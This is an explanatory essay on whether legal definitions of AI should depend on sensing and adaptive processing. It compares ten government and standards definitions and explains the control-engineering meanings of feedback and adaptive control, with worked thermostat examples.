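# Whether legal definitions of AI should hinge on sensing and adaptive processing

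## What would it mean to define AI by sensing and adaptation?

A legal definition of artificial intelligence (AI) determines which computer systems a law's AI rules cover. Legislators in the United States and the European Union have written several since 2018, but none has won general acceptance. One proposal would count a system as AI only if, in operation, it senses its surroundings and adapts its processing to what it senses. This sensing-and-adaptation test avoids the word "intelligence", which is hard to define. But both of its terms come from control engineering, and control engineers were building machines that sense, and some that adapt, long before any legislature took an interest in AI. Whether the test would distinguish AI from automation in general depends largely on what a drafter means by "adapt".

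### What a scope definition decides

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides a regulation's scope of application into four parts: what it regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and from when. A definition of AI belongs to the first part, which lawyers call the material scope. If one clause applies the regulation to AI and another defines AI, the reach of the whole law depends on how the drafters word that definition.

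Under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, a manufacturer of brake controllers, for example, must first determine whether its controller is an AI system. If it is not, the Act imposes no duties, even if a brake failure could kill people. If it is, the manufacturer must then check the Act's risk categories, and may still have no duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act.

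A scope definition does not rank dangers, so it can cover a harmless program and exclude a lethal machine. A machine excluded from an AI law is still subject to general rules on product safety and liability, which apply to brakes regardless of what controls them. The definition of AI also usually works alongside other terms. Aspen Digital, a policy programme that has published a handbook of such definitions, observes that terms like "high-risk system" and "developer" often determine who has to do what.

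### The parts of a sensing machine

An electronic thermostat has three parts that matter here. A sensor measures the temperature of the room. A controller, in this case a very small computer, compares the measurement with the temperature the householder has chosen and works out a response. An actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, carries out the response by switching the boiler on or off. When the room warms up, the sensor registers the change and the cycle begins again. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes the same circuit in industrial terms, with control valves, breakers and motors as typical actuators. Engineers call this process feedback, or closed-loop, control because the controller uses the measured result of one action to compute the next.

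The thermostat's computer is also an embedded system, meaning a computer built into a product to run one of its functions. Cars, aircraft, infusion pumps and factory presses contain many of these systems. Nearly all of the systems take readings from sensors, and many can hurt someone if they go wrong.

A thermostat passes the sensing half of the test, but some of what people call AI may not. An e-mail spam filter receives text and has no physical sensor. If "senses" requires one, the definition excludes the filter, along with chatbots and software that ranks job applicants, however sophisticated they are. If receiving any data counts as sensing, the requirement excludes almost nothing, since nearly every useful program takes some input. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking for common EU definitions, used the broader reading for what it called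 smart robots, accepting autonomy gained "through sensors and/or by exchanging data".

Schuett considers a definition based on physical interaction, in which a system uses sensors to perceive its environment and actuators to manipulate it. This definition is precise and easy to apply, but it covers vending machines as well as industrial robots. Since both kinds of system use sensors, a legal definition would have to rely mostly on adaptation to distinguish them.

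### Three readings of "adaptive"

A system can be described as a rule, *y* = *f*(*x*), where *f* turns the sensor reading *x* into an output *y*, the command to the actuator. "Adaptive" can describe the output *y*, the origin of *f*, or how *f* changes after the product leaves the factory. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the word "adaptation" covers several such processes.

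On the loosest reading, a system adapts if its output changes when its input changes, even if the rule connecting them stays the same. Suppose a thermostat switches the heating on below 19.5 degrees and off above 20.5. It behaves differently in January and July but follows the same rule in both months. Sienicki and Sienicki use the thermostat to show that responding to change is not evidence of learning. If responding to change is enough to make a system AI, every thermostat is AI, and so is a lift door that reopens when something blocks it. There is precedent for this breadth in the textbook chapter *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, which lists thermostats, worms, airplanes and countries among the agents that act in an environment, although it treats intelligence as a matter of degree.

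**Learning before release.** This distinction depends on where a system's rule came from. People write the rule in a fixed-rule system, while in machine learning developers write a general procedure that works out the rule from examples. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a spam filter. Developers collect e-mails that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam", and a training program searches them for patterns associated with each label. The finished filter then applies those patterns to new e-mails.

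Training adjusts a set of numbers called the model's parameters. A neural network, which is a model made of layers of simple calculations, may have millions of them. To train one to detect pedestrians, developers repeatedly run labelled pictures through it, measure how far its answers are from the labels, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. No engineer writes down what a pedestrian looks like. The paper *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), on the safety of automated driving, describes this as a useful dividing line between systems that are completely specified by human knowledge and systems that are not.

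The distinction between learned and hand-written rules is useful but not perfectly sharp, because engineers also use test data to choose the constants in hand-written rules. A brake engineer who lowers a threshold after driving forty laps has, in a small way, taken a rule from data. A drafter who relied on learning before release to define AI would have to specify how much of a rule must come from data and whether a machine must extract it.

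Once training ends, developers commonly fix a model's parameters and ship the frozen model, which medical regulators call "locked". Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), writing from the US Food and Drug Administration in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, call an algorithm locked if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. They describe locked models as the traditional choice for clinical AI. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) makes the stronger claim that regulators had until then approved only locked medical AI.

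A device's model is frozen so that it won't develop behaviour that nobody has evaluated, but it then can't adapt when conditions change. Burgon and colleagues simulated such changes with an X-ray classifier by altering the mix of image sources in four steps. The classifier's accuracy held roughly steady when they retrained the whole network at each step, but declined when they let only the last layer change.

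On the strictest reading, a system adapts only if its rule changes after release. A thermostat that records how fast a particular house warms up and revises its starting times accordingly adapts in this sense. A frozen neural network does not, however much data it was trained on. *Are Thermostats Artificially Intelligent?*, an essay from the data science podcast Data Skeptic, describes a deployed model as "nothing more than a static rules engine" and concludes that anyone who refuses to call a thermostat AI should refuse the label to most machine learning models too. That conclusion follows if the definition depends on adaptation after release, but not if it depends on the origin of the rule, because the thermostat and the model have little in common in that respect.

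One way to check for adaptation in use is to give the system the same input on two dates and see whether the output differs, which is close to how the Commission describes self-learning. This check can mislead, because a system's output can change while its rule stays the same. At exactly 20 degrees, the simple thermostat above may be heating or idle, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too warm. Its rule is fixed, but it stores that one fact about the recent past. Language models raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, a deployed model can respond differently to new instructions and examples while its parameters stay the same, and the software around it may keep notes in an external memory. Even a self-adjusting machine could be described as a fixed rule that uses its own settings as data, so a drafter has to say which stored numbers belong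 to the rule and which are data the rule uses.

Whether a system counts as adaptive also depends on who makes the change. Burgon and colleagues reserve "adaptive" for models that developers retrain in stages, releasing a new version each time, and not for models that learn continuously from every new case. If a new version from the manufacturer counted as adaptation, any product that accepts software updates would qualify. The sensing-and-adaptation test appears to require that the system itself adapt to what it senses. On that wording, a medical model updated in versions would fail the test, even though its own field calls it adaptive.

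Two EU texts from within a decade of each other already use nearly the same word in different senses. The Parliament's 2017 resolution listed "the adaptation of its behaviour and actions to the environment" among the characteristics of a smart robot, and listed self-learning separately, as optional. Adaptation there must therefore mean something less than self-learning, most naturally responsiveness. Under the AI Act, "adaptiveness" means self-learning while the system is in use.

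### Four test systems

Four machines make the differences concrete. All of them have sensors, and all are real kinds of product or close to it.

The simplest is the wall thermostat with two fixed thresholds.

Electronic stability control, which helps keep a skidding car on the road, is far more consequential. Its sensors measure the steering angle, the speed of each wheel and how fast the car is turning about its vertical axis. The controller compares the path the driver is steering with the path the car is taking, and if they differ, it brakes individual wheels to correct the car's path. This example assumes that engineers wrote the rule and set its constants before the car was sold, and that nothing in the car changes them afterwards.

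A self-tuning industrial controller might hold a furnace at a set temperature. While it runs, it uses its own measurements to estimate how strongly the furnace responds to fuel, and recalculates its settings as the lining wears or the load changes. This is an example of adaptive control, a branch of engineering that dates from the 1950s. People wrote the procedure for revising the settings, but the controller's measurements of the furnace determine which settings it uses on a given day.

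The last is a neural network, frozen after training, that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a demonstrator of this kind that its developers ran only in simulation. Radar finds an object ahead, the network judges from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian, and a braking module applies full force if a collision is imminent. Another component checks for images unlike anything in the training data. The network can miss a person or mistake a traffic cone for one, which could make the car brake unnecessarily.

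| Test system | Responsiveness | Learning before release | Adaptation in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a fixed rule | Yes | No | No |
| Electronic stability control | Yes | No | No |
| Self-tuning industrial controller | Yes | No | Yes |
| Frozen pedestrian detector | Yes | Yes | No |

If "adaptive" means responsive, the definition covers everything in the table. If it means learning before release, the definition covers only the pedestrian detector, and if it means adapting during use, only the furnace controller. No reading of "adaptive" covers stability control without also covering the thermostat.

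### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Schuett calls a legal definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating, given the regulation's purpose, and under-inclusive if it omits cases it should cover. In EU law, the objection to over-inclusion rests on the principle of proportionality, which bars the Union from going further than its objectives require. Under-inclusion makes a law less effective.

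New York City ran into the first problem. In 2017, the city council created a task force to examine the city's use of automated decision systems. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), one city agency argued at a hearing that the task force's definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen-month term, the task force had narrowed its goal to defining which systems should come under oversight.

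A definition of AI that is too narrow can exclude systems a regulator would worry about. Schuett gives the example of a definition that requires a system to achieve its goals, which would leave out an autonomous vehicle that cannot reliably identify pedestrians. An overly narrow definition also invites evasion. If only adaptation during use counted, a manufacturer could avoid the definition by freezing the model and releasing a retrained version every month.

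A definition that leaves out a system it should cover is a worse error than one that includes a system it shouldn't. If the definition wrongly includes a thermostat, a law that later sorts systems by risk can exempt it at that stage, and its maker will only have had to check whether it is exempt. No later provision in the same law can cover a system that the definition left out.

Both labels also depend on the law's purpose. If legislators want to control behaviour that emerges only after a product has passed its tests, a definition can reasonably exclude the frozen pedestrian detector and cover the furnace controller. If they are worried about rules that no person wrote and few can read, the detector is the central case. If they want to prevent injuries from automation of any kind, a definition that excludes stability control fails, however it classifies the other three.

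## What do existing definitions of AI require?

Governments and standards bodies have written at least ten influential definitions of AI since 2018, and none of the ten requires a system to adapt in use. Only one, in a US statute, requires a system to perceive anything. Most of the ten derive from the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and traced most of their definitions back to OECD texts. Drafters copied the OECD's wording at different dates, so their definitions reflect different versions of it.

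### Perception in the first OECD definition

In 2018 the OECD formed a group of more than 50 experts to prepare principles for AI. The group's model of an AI system closely resembles a thermostat. According to the OECD's *How artificial intelligence works*, the AI system has sensors that collect raw data from the environment, "operational logic" that interprets the data, and actuators that change the environment. Sun and colleagues trace this model to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which treats AI systems as agents that perceive their surroundings and act on them.

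Under the experts' definition, an AI system uses inputs from machines, people or both to "perceive" environments, abstracts those perceptions into models, and uses the models to formulate options. The OECD still quoted a version of this wording in a presentation two years later (OECD, 2021).

In May 2019, governments adopted a shorter text, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" for human-defined objectives, and added that AI systems operate "with varying levels of autonomy". The definition no longer mentioned perceiving, and it did not mention learning or adaptation. Under this definition, a thermostat is an AI system if switching on a boiler counts as a decision.

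The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter, which became law in January 2021, brought perception back into the definition of AI by combining the two OECD versions. The first sentence of its definition, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), follows the governments' text almost word for word. The second follows the experts' text: AI systems use inputs to "perceive real and virtual environments", turn what they perceive into models by automated analysis, and use "model inference" to arrive at options.

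This is the closest any of the ten comes to requiring sensing, but the requirement is weak because the environment can be virtual, so a program that reads a database may count as perceiving one. Taken literally, "real and virtual" would require a system to perceive both kinds of environment. Few systems do, so a court would presumably read "and" as "or".

The modelling step excludes more systems. The OECD's experts had allowed models to be built by hand, but Congress kept only automated modelling. The frozen pedestrian detector passes because it turns camera images into a judgement about what is on the road without human help. Electronic stability control is harder to classify. Engineers wrote its description of how the car behaves, which suggests that it fails. But the controller also continuously estimates the car's motion, and a lawyer could call that estimate a model abstracted from perceptions.

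The statute does not require AI to learn, either before or after release. Congress defined machine learning in a separate paragraph of the same section, as one application of AI.

Other drafters have used the definition for purposes well beyond the research programme it was written for. According to the Aspen Digital handbook *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), many executive orders from both the Biden and Trump administrations use it.

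### What the OECD changed in 2023

By 2023 the governments' definition looked dated, because ChatGPT and similar systems produce text and images, which few people would call predictions or decisions. The OECD also wanted its wording to match the rules under discussion elsewhere, including in the EU and Japan. Its Council adopted a revised definition on 8 November 2023, and the OECD published a post that showed and explained each edit.

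The OECD's first edit replaced "a given set of human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" objectives. One of its examples of a system with implicit objectives is a driving system that engineers program to obey traffic rules without programming in the rules' purpose, which is to protect lives. Another is a language model, which acquires some of its objectives from imitating human text and from human feedback.

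Next, the OECD replaced the main verb. A system that "can" make predictions, recommendations or decisions became one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", with predictions and decisions as examples of outputs. The OECD explains that a system infers when it computes an output by running input from its environment through one or more models. For instance, an image recogniser infers when it turns the pixels of a picture into a label.

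The OECD also made two smaller edits. It added "content" to the list of outputs so that generative systems would clearly count, and it changed "real" environments to "physical" ones, reasoning that virtual environments are real too.

In its last edit, the OECD added adaptiveness to the sentence on autonomy and removed the phrase "are designed to operate with". The sentence now reads: "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment."

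The OECD added adaptiveness because some systems keep changing after release, such as a voice recogniser that adjusts to its user. It chose "vary" because readers could have misread the old phrase, "operate with varying levels", as describing a single system whose level rises and falls over time. The new sentence compares one system with another. A voice recogniser that keeps adjusting has a high level of adaptiveness and a frozen X-ray classifier has none, but both can be AI systems.

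In its 2024 explanatory memorandum on the new definition, the OECD notes that a model's parameters "usually remain fixed after deployment", a passage that Sun and colleagues quote. Requiring systems to adapt after deployment would therefore have excluded most of the generative systems that the revision was meant to include.

The memorandum still treats adaptation after release as a serious matter for regulators. The OECD's *What is AI?*, a post that explains the memorandum, says that later adaptation can invalidate a developer's initial safety assurances. A certifier has only one version of a frozen model to examine, but must vouch for every version a self-changing model might become, under any data it might meet. Automated tests built into the adaptation process could make this somewhat easier. The difficulty is a good reason to place extra duties on adaptive systems, but it is no reason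 to exclude frozen systems from the definition of AI, and the OECD did not use it to do so.

### How sensing shrank to input

The OECD defined sensors loosely from the beginning. In its experts' scheme, sensors and actuators "can be either machines or people". One example is a credit-scoring system, which uses data about a borrower and rules supplied by humans to recommend whether to approve a loan. Sun and colleagues observe that a scoring program has no physical actuator of its own. It is a complete AI system only if the bank employee who approves or refuses the loan counts as the actuator. By the same logic, a clerk who types in the borrower's income would count as a sensor.

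In its 2022 framework for classifying AI systems, the OECD merged "perceiving" with "data/input" to simplify the scheme. Sun and colleagues criticise the merger because it hides the components that collect data and prepare it for the model. The 2023 revision left only "the input it receives" in the definition itself. The explanatory memorandum still includes people among the possible sensors, and the OECD's post on it adds that input can be a user's prompt or a search query.

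Under the OECD's broad reading of "senses", a system senses its surroundings if someone gives it information. If a drafter took the sensing half of the sensing-and-adaptation test from the OECD, that half would exclude almost nothing.

The definition therefore relies on the word "infers" to separate AI from other software, and the OECD interprets that word broadly. Its memorandum counts decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions leading to an output, among AI models. A thermostat with two thresholds could count as a very small decision tree. The OECD's examples of systems with implicit objectives include a driving system with the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop." The OECD accepts that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software, and suggests that lawmakers may need further criteria to narrow the definition for particular uses.

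### Three laws built on the revised wording

The EU's legislators arrived at similar wording separately, although they and the OECD followed each other's work. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal covered software built with any technique on an attached list. A 2022 draft, which appears in the chart *International definitions of AI*, instead described a system with "elements of autonomy" that "infers how to achieve" its objectives. The final wording, in Article 3(1) of the AI Act, covers a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", but it must infer from its input how to generate outputs.

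The EU thus kept the phrase about autonomy that the OECD had just dropped as ambiguous. It says a system "may" be adaptive, which makes it clearer than the OECD's "vary" that a system can have no adaptiveness at all. Article 3 defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by" the system, so a system may have its own sensors but does not need them.

The EU departs from the OECD mainly in Recital 12, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles. Under the recital, the definition should not cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", an exclusion that the OECD's definition lacks. The recital also describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. The European Commission accordingly treats autonomy and inference as necessary and adaptiveness as optional.

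California adopted a common definition of AI for several of its codes in 2024, through Assembly Bill 2885. The definition covers "an engineered or machine-based system" that can infer from its input how to generate outputs, and it doesn't mention adaptiveness. It also changes the OECD's sentence on autonomy from plural to singular, so that the system "varies in its level of autonomy". Read literally, this describes a single machine whose autonomy goes up and down, a misreading the OECD had rewritten its own sentence to prevent. California's legislators are unlikely to have meant to exclude machines whose autonomy stays constant.

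South Korea's AI Basic Act defines AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities, such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgement and language comprehension. It defines an AI system as one based on AI that infers outputs for given objectives, with various levels of autonomy and adaptability. Perception is only an example, so a system can qualify without it. Like the OECD's definition, the Act refers to levels of adaptability, but it does not tie adaptability to the period after release.

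### Definitions that cover more

The oldest of the ten is section 238(g) of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, which became law in August 2018. Congress wrote it for the Department of Defense, and it consists of five alternatives, any one of which is enough:

- a system that performs tasks in "varying and unpredictable circumstances" without significant human oversight, or that can learn from experience;
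- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
- a system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks;
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task;
- a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that perceives, plans and acts to achieve goals.

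This definition mentions both perception and learning, but a system can qualify without either. Electronic stability control probably fits the first alternative, because it works on ice, gravel and wet leaves, responds to skids that nobody can predict, and brakes the wheels without waiting for the driver's approval. A thermostat arguably fits too, because the weather varies unpredictably.

Mark Dalton, who wrote the entry on section 238(g) in the handbook by Adams and colleagues, concludes that the section's drafters preferred comprehensiveness to precision. This was reasonable for their purpose, because the definition gave a very large department a shared vocabulary and supported the budget for its AI work, and neither use places a duty on thermostat makers. But the handbook reports that legislators adopt this definition by reference, unchanged, more often than any other. A product safety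 law that adopts it will define AI just as broadly.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, is broad for a different reason. According to Sun and colleagues, NIST adapted its definition from the OECD's 2019 text and from ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), an international standard on AI terminology. The definition covers an engineered or machine-based system that can generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives, and it allows for varying levels of autonomy. Because NIST worked from the 2019 text, its definition doesn't include "infers" or "adaptiveness", and the reference to perceiving had already been removed.

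The definition in ISO/IEC 22989 requires even less: an "engineered system" that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have defined. A note adds that the level of automation can vary. The definition doesn't use "autonomy" because the standard limits that word to systems that can change their own goal or domain of use without outside control, which hardly any product does. Without their surrounding text, the NIST and ISO definitions would both cover the stability control in a car's brakes. In practice, brakes are left out largely because both documents have AI in their titles, so engineers wouldn't consult them to classify a brake.

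### The UK's "adaptivity"

The United Kingdom came closest to making adaptation the centre of a definition. Its government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, concedes that no general definition of AI "enjoys widespread consensus", as the Law Gazette noted. The government instead picked out two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, that it thought called for special regulation. It reasoned, according to Center for Data Innovation's *An Overview of the UK's New Approach to AI* (2023), that adaptivity makes a system's logic and results hard to explain, and that autonomy makes it hard to decide who is responsible for them.

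The UK government uses "adaptivity" to mean more than adaptation in use. Jo Frears, a technology lawyer whose commentary appears in Practice Source's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation (UK)*, explains that the term refers to "initial or continual training", so a model that developers train once and then freeze is adaptive. The pedestrian detector therefore qualifies, stability control does not, and the self-tuning furnace controller might, if re-estimating a few settings counts as continual training. The UK definition is closer to the sensing-and-adaptation test in wording than in scope, because it counts learning at any stage and does not require sensing.

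It was also unclear whether a system needs both characteristics. The white paper described AI as products and services that are "adaptable" and "autonomous", but Frears took this to mean either or both. If autonomy alone were enough, stability control and thermostats would be AI. The white paper's examples do not settle the point. In the foreword, the UK government cites a satnav plotting the fastest route as an everyday use of AI, although a hand-written search algorithm can find that route without training.

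The definition never gained legal force. The white paper asked existing regulators to apply a set of principles within their own fields, and the UK still has no general AI statute. In early December 2026, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government wanted international agreement on safeguards before introducing such a statute, and would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek that agreement. A few days later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a UK AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026).

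In October 2026, ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes it as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The clause is aimed at companies, unlike the white paper's plan to regulate AI by its characteristics.

### The ten definitions compared

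In the table, "required" means that a system without the property falls outside the definition. "Optional" means that the definition mentions the property but a system can qualify without it. The entry is also "optional" if the definition states only that systems vary in the property, because that sets no minimum. The sensing column covers any kind of perception, including perception of virtual environments, but not merely receiving input. The inference column covers reasoning and learning from data as well as explicit references to inference.

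| Definition | Sensing | Adaptation in use | Inference | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| OECD, 2023 | Absent | Optional | Required | Optional |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | Absent | Optional | Required | Required |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Required | Absent | Required | Absent |
| US defence act for fiscal 2019, section 238(g) | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
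| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| California, 2024 | Absent | Absent | Required | Optional |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Optional | Optional | Required | Optional |
| UK white paper, 2023 | Absent | Optional | Required | Required |

Some entries are judgement calls. The entry for sensing under 9401(3) treats the statute's second sentence as part of the definition, but a court might read it as a description of how AI systems usually work. The UK's entry for inference is based on the white paper's account of adaptivity, in which a system trains and operates by inferring patterns in data. The ISO entry for autonomy refers to what the standard calls automation.

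A law that adopted the strictest form of the sensing-and-adaptation test would therefore differ from all ten definitions. It would exclude the frozen pedestrian detector, which meets all of them on a natural reading. Inference is the most common requirement, but definitions that use the word do not necessarily cover the same systems. Of the six that require it, only the EU's comes with an express exclusion for rules that people wrote.

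Five of the ten definitions are law in late 2026. The two US federal definitions remain in statute, California's has applied since January 2025, and South Korea's Act took effect in January 2026. The EU's definition has applied since 2 February 2025. The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act changed the meaning of "safety component" in Article 3 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but did not change the definition of an AI system.

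The other five definitions are not legally binding by themselves. The OECD's 2023 wording is part of a recommendation to governments, NIST and ISO offer theirs for voluntary use, and the UK's is a statement of policy. The OECD has replaced its 2019 wording, but much of it survives in US law in 9401(3).

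## What do control engineers mean by sensing, feedback and adaptation?

Control engineers classify controllers by what they measure and what changes while they run. Engineers use "adaptive" fairly narrowly, so many controllers that cope well with changing conditions do not qualify.

A heated room is enough to show the differences. Let *T* be the room's temperature in degrees, *u* the heating power and *t* the time in hours, and suppose it is 0 degrees outside. The room then obeys

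d*T*/d*t* = −*aT* + *bu*

The left side is how fast the temperature changes. The term *aT* is the heat that leaks out, which grows as the room gets warmer, and *bu* is the heat from the radiators. In this example, *a* = 0.1, *b* = 1 and the target is 20 degrees. Engineers call the thing they are controlling the plant, which here is the room.

### Controllers whose rules stay fixed

Open-loop control, such as a toaster's timer, does not measure its result. To hold the room at 20 degrees, the heating must replace the heat that leaks out, so *bu* must equal 0.1 × 20, or 2. If *b* is 1, an installer can set *u* permanently to 2. If half the radiators then fail, *b* drops to 0.5 and the room cools to 10 degrees, but *u* stays at 2 because no sensor measures the temperature.

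Feedback control does measure the result. The simplest version sets the heating in proportion to the error, *u* = *K*(20 − *T*). The number *K* is the gain, meaning how strongly the controller responds to each degree of error. The room settles where heat delivered equals heat lost:

*T* = 20*bK* / (*a* + *bK*)

With *K* = 1, the room settles at 18.2 degrees. It can't settle at 20, because at 20 degrees the error is zero and the heating is off. If *b* halves, the room settles at 16.7 degrees, which is cold but much better than 10. The controller has responded to the failure, though its rule hasn't changed.

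Industry's standard controller, PID, adds two terms. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. Writing *e* for the error, 20 − *T*, the rule is

*u* = *Ke* + *I* ∫*e* d*t* + *D* d*e*/d*t*

where *K*, *I* and *D* are constants. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error accumulated so far, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The integral term keeps growing for as long as the room is too cold, so with suitable constants the room reaches 20 degrees exactly. When *b* halves, the integral term grows until the heating has doubled from 2 to 4, and the room returns to 20.

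Engineers do not call this controller adaptive, because *K*, *I* and *D* have not changed. They treat the accumulated error as data that the rule uses. Someone watching only the thermometer might call the controller adaptive, because it has fully compensated for a fault that no one reported to it.

In gain scheduling, *K* does change. According to lecture slides by Hovakimyan, a control theorist at the University of Illinois, designers in the early 1950s found that one fixed gain was not enough for autopilots that had to work over a wide range of altitudes and speeds. A tail surface that turns an aircraft sharply in dense air has little effect in thin air. One remedy was to store a table of gains and select from it based on measured flight conditions. The heating controller could similarly have a sensor on the radiator valves and a table with two entries, *K* = 1 when all the radiators are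 open and *K* = 2 when half are closed. Closing half the radiators would then leave the room at 18.2 degrees.

Even so, people wrote every entry in the table, and the entries don't change. The table also fails if *b* drops for a reason that no sensor detects, such as sludge in the pipes. *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, by Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes a flight controller with a separate part for each idea. A gain schedule handles the conditions that designers expect, and an adaptive component adjusts its own parameters to deal with the remaining uncertainty.

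State estimation deals with a different problem, which is that sensors are noisy and some quantities have no sensor at all. The Kalman filter, which dates from 1960, combines a model's prediction with a measurement:

estimate = prediction + *L* × (measurement − prediction)

Suppose the model predicts 18 degrees and a thermometer reads 19. If the thermometer's error has three times the variance of the prediction's error, *L* is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, and the estimate is 18.25. A car's computer can use similar calculations to estimate how fast the car is sliding sideways, based on its speed, rotation and acceleration. The estimate changes with every reading, and *L* often changes too. But for a linear model with known noise levels, an engineer can calculate every value of *L* before the first reading arrives, so the rule for updating the estimate is fixed. The exception is a filter designed to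 estimate *b* as well, whose estimates can then feed an adaptive controller.

In model predictive control, the computer uses a model at each step to predict the effect of possible heating schedules over the next few hours. From the schedules within the boiler's capacity, it picks the one that scores best on a formula, for example the one with the smallest total of (20 − *T*)² + *ru*², where *r* sets how heavily fuel use counts. It then carries out only the first step, measures again and makes a new plan. Given a weather forecast, it can start heating before a cold evening arrives. This category most resembles thinking ahead. If engineers supplied the model and the formula, though, the same measurements and forecast will produce the same plan next year as they do today.

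### Adaptive control

The idea of adaptation is almost as old as control engineering, according to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021). In 1957, two engineers borrowed the term from biology and defined an adaptive controller as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to perform better. Competing definitions soon followed, differing on what adapts, in response to what, and how quickly.

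A definition from a 1959 US Air Force symposium, given in NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), is very close to the sensing-and-adaptation test. The definition concerned autopilots, and it describes a system that changes its parameters "through an internal process of measurement, evaluation, and adjustment" to suit a changing environment.

There are two main types of adaptive controller. In model-reference adaptive control, designers specify how the plant ought to respond, and the controller adjusts its own parameters to reduce the gap between the actual response and the specified one. The earliest well-known method, the MIT rule of 1958, is

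d*θ*/d*t* = −*k* *e* ∇*e*

Here *θ* is the parameter to adjust, *e* is now the gap between the two responses, ∇*e* is the rate at which the gap changes as *θ* changes, and *k* sets the speed of adjustment. The controller keeps moving *θ* in the direction that reduces *e*².

The other type is the self-tuning controller, like the one on the furnace, which works from an estimate of the plant. Suppose the room has one that starts with the correct value of *a* and has the design rule *K* = 1/*b*. After half the radiators fail, the room settles at 16.7 degrees with the heating at 3.33. Rearranging the room equation gives

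*b* = (d*T*/d*t* + *aT*) / *u* = (0 + 1.67) / 3.33 = 0.5

The controller therefore raises *K* to 2, and the room returns to 18.2 degrees. After the failure, the room took 1.7 hours instead of 0.9 to cover about two-thirds of any temperature change, and the new gain brings that time back to 0.9 hours.

The self-tuning controller adapts in use because it changes its rule after the failure based on what it measured. It does this without machine learning in the usual sense, since it has no training set or neural network and estimates a single number by division. It also leaves the room colder than the PID controller did, although the PID controller's rule never changed. Adaptation in use is therefore a poor guide to how well a controller works, and a practical design would probably combine the self-tuning with an integral term.

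Adaptation can go wrong. If the radiators still work but an open window doubles the heat loss, *a* becomes 0.2 and the room again settles at 16.7 degrees with the heating at 3.33. The controller still uses *a* = 0.1, so it wrongly estimates that *b* has halved and raises *K* to 2. The higher gain happens to help while the window is open, but once the window closes, the gain is twice what the designer intended until the controller corrects its estimate. A room can tolerate that, but in a machine with delays between command and response, doubling the gain can start a growing oscillation.

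Estimating *b* also requires the heating to be on, because the formula fails when *u* is zero. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe Feldbaum's 1960 proposal for dual control, in which a controller must probe the plant to learn about it while acting cautiously enough to keep it stable. These aims conflict because too much probing worsens control, while too little slows learning.

Engineers soon found that the MIT rule could cause instability, especially if there was a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. From the 1960s they replaced it with methods based on the work of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. With these methods, a designer looks for a quantity, somewhat like energy, that provably never grows while the controller adapts. In the early 1980s, researchers showed that even these controllers could fail when the plant had disturbances or dynamics missing from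 the model, and they worked on remedies for much of the decade.

| Controller | What it senses | What changes while it runs | Adaptation in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | Nothing about the result | Nothing, or steps on a timetable | No |
| Proportional feedback | The result | The output | No |
| PID | The result | The output and the accumulated error | No |
| Gain scheduling | The result and the operating conditions | The gain, from a fixed table | No |
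| Kalman filter | Noisy or partial measurements | The estimate of the plant's state | No, unless it also estimates the plant's parameters |
| Model predictive control | The result, sometimes with forecasts | The plan | No, if the model is fixed |
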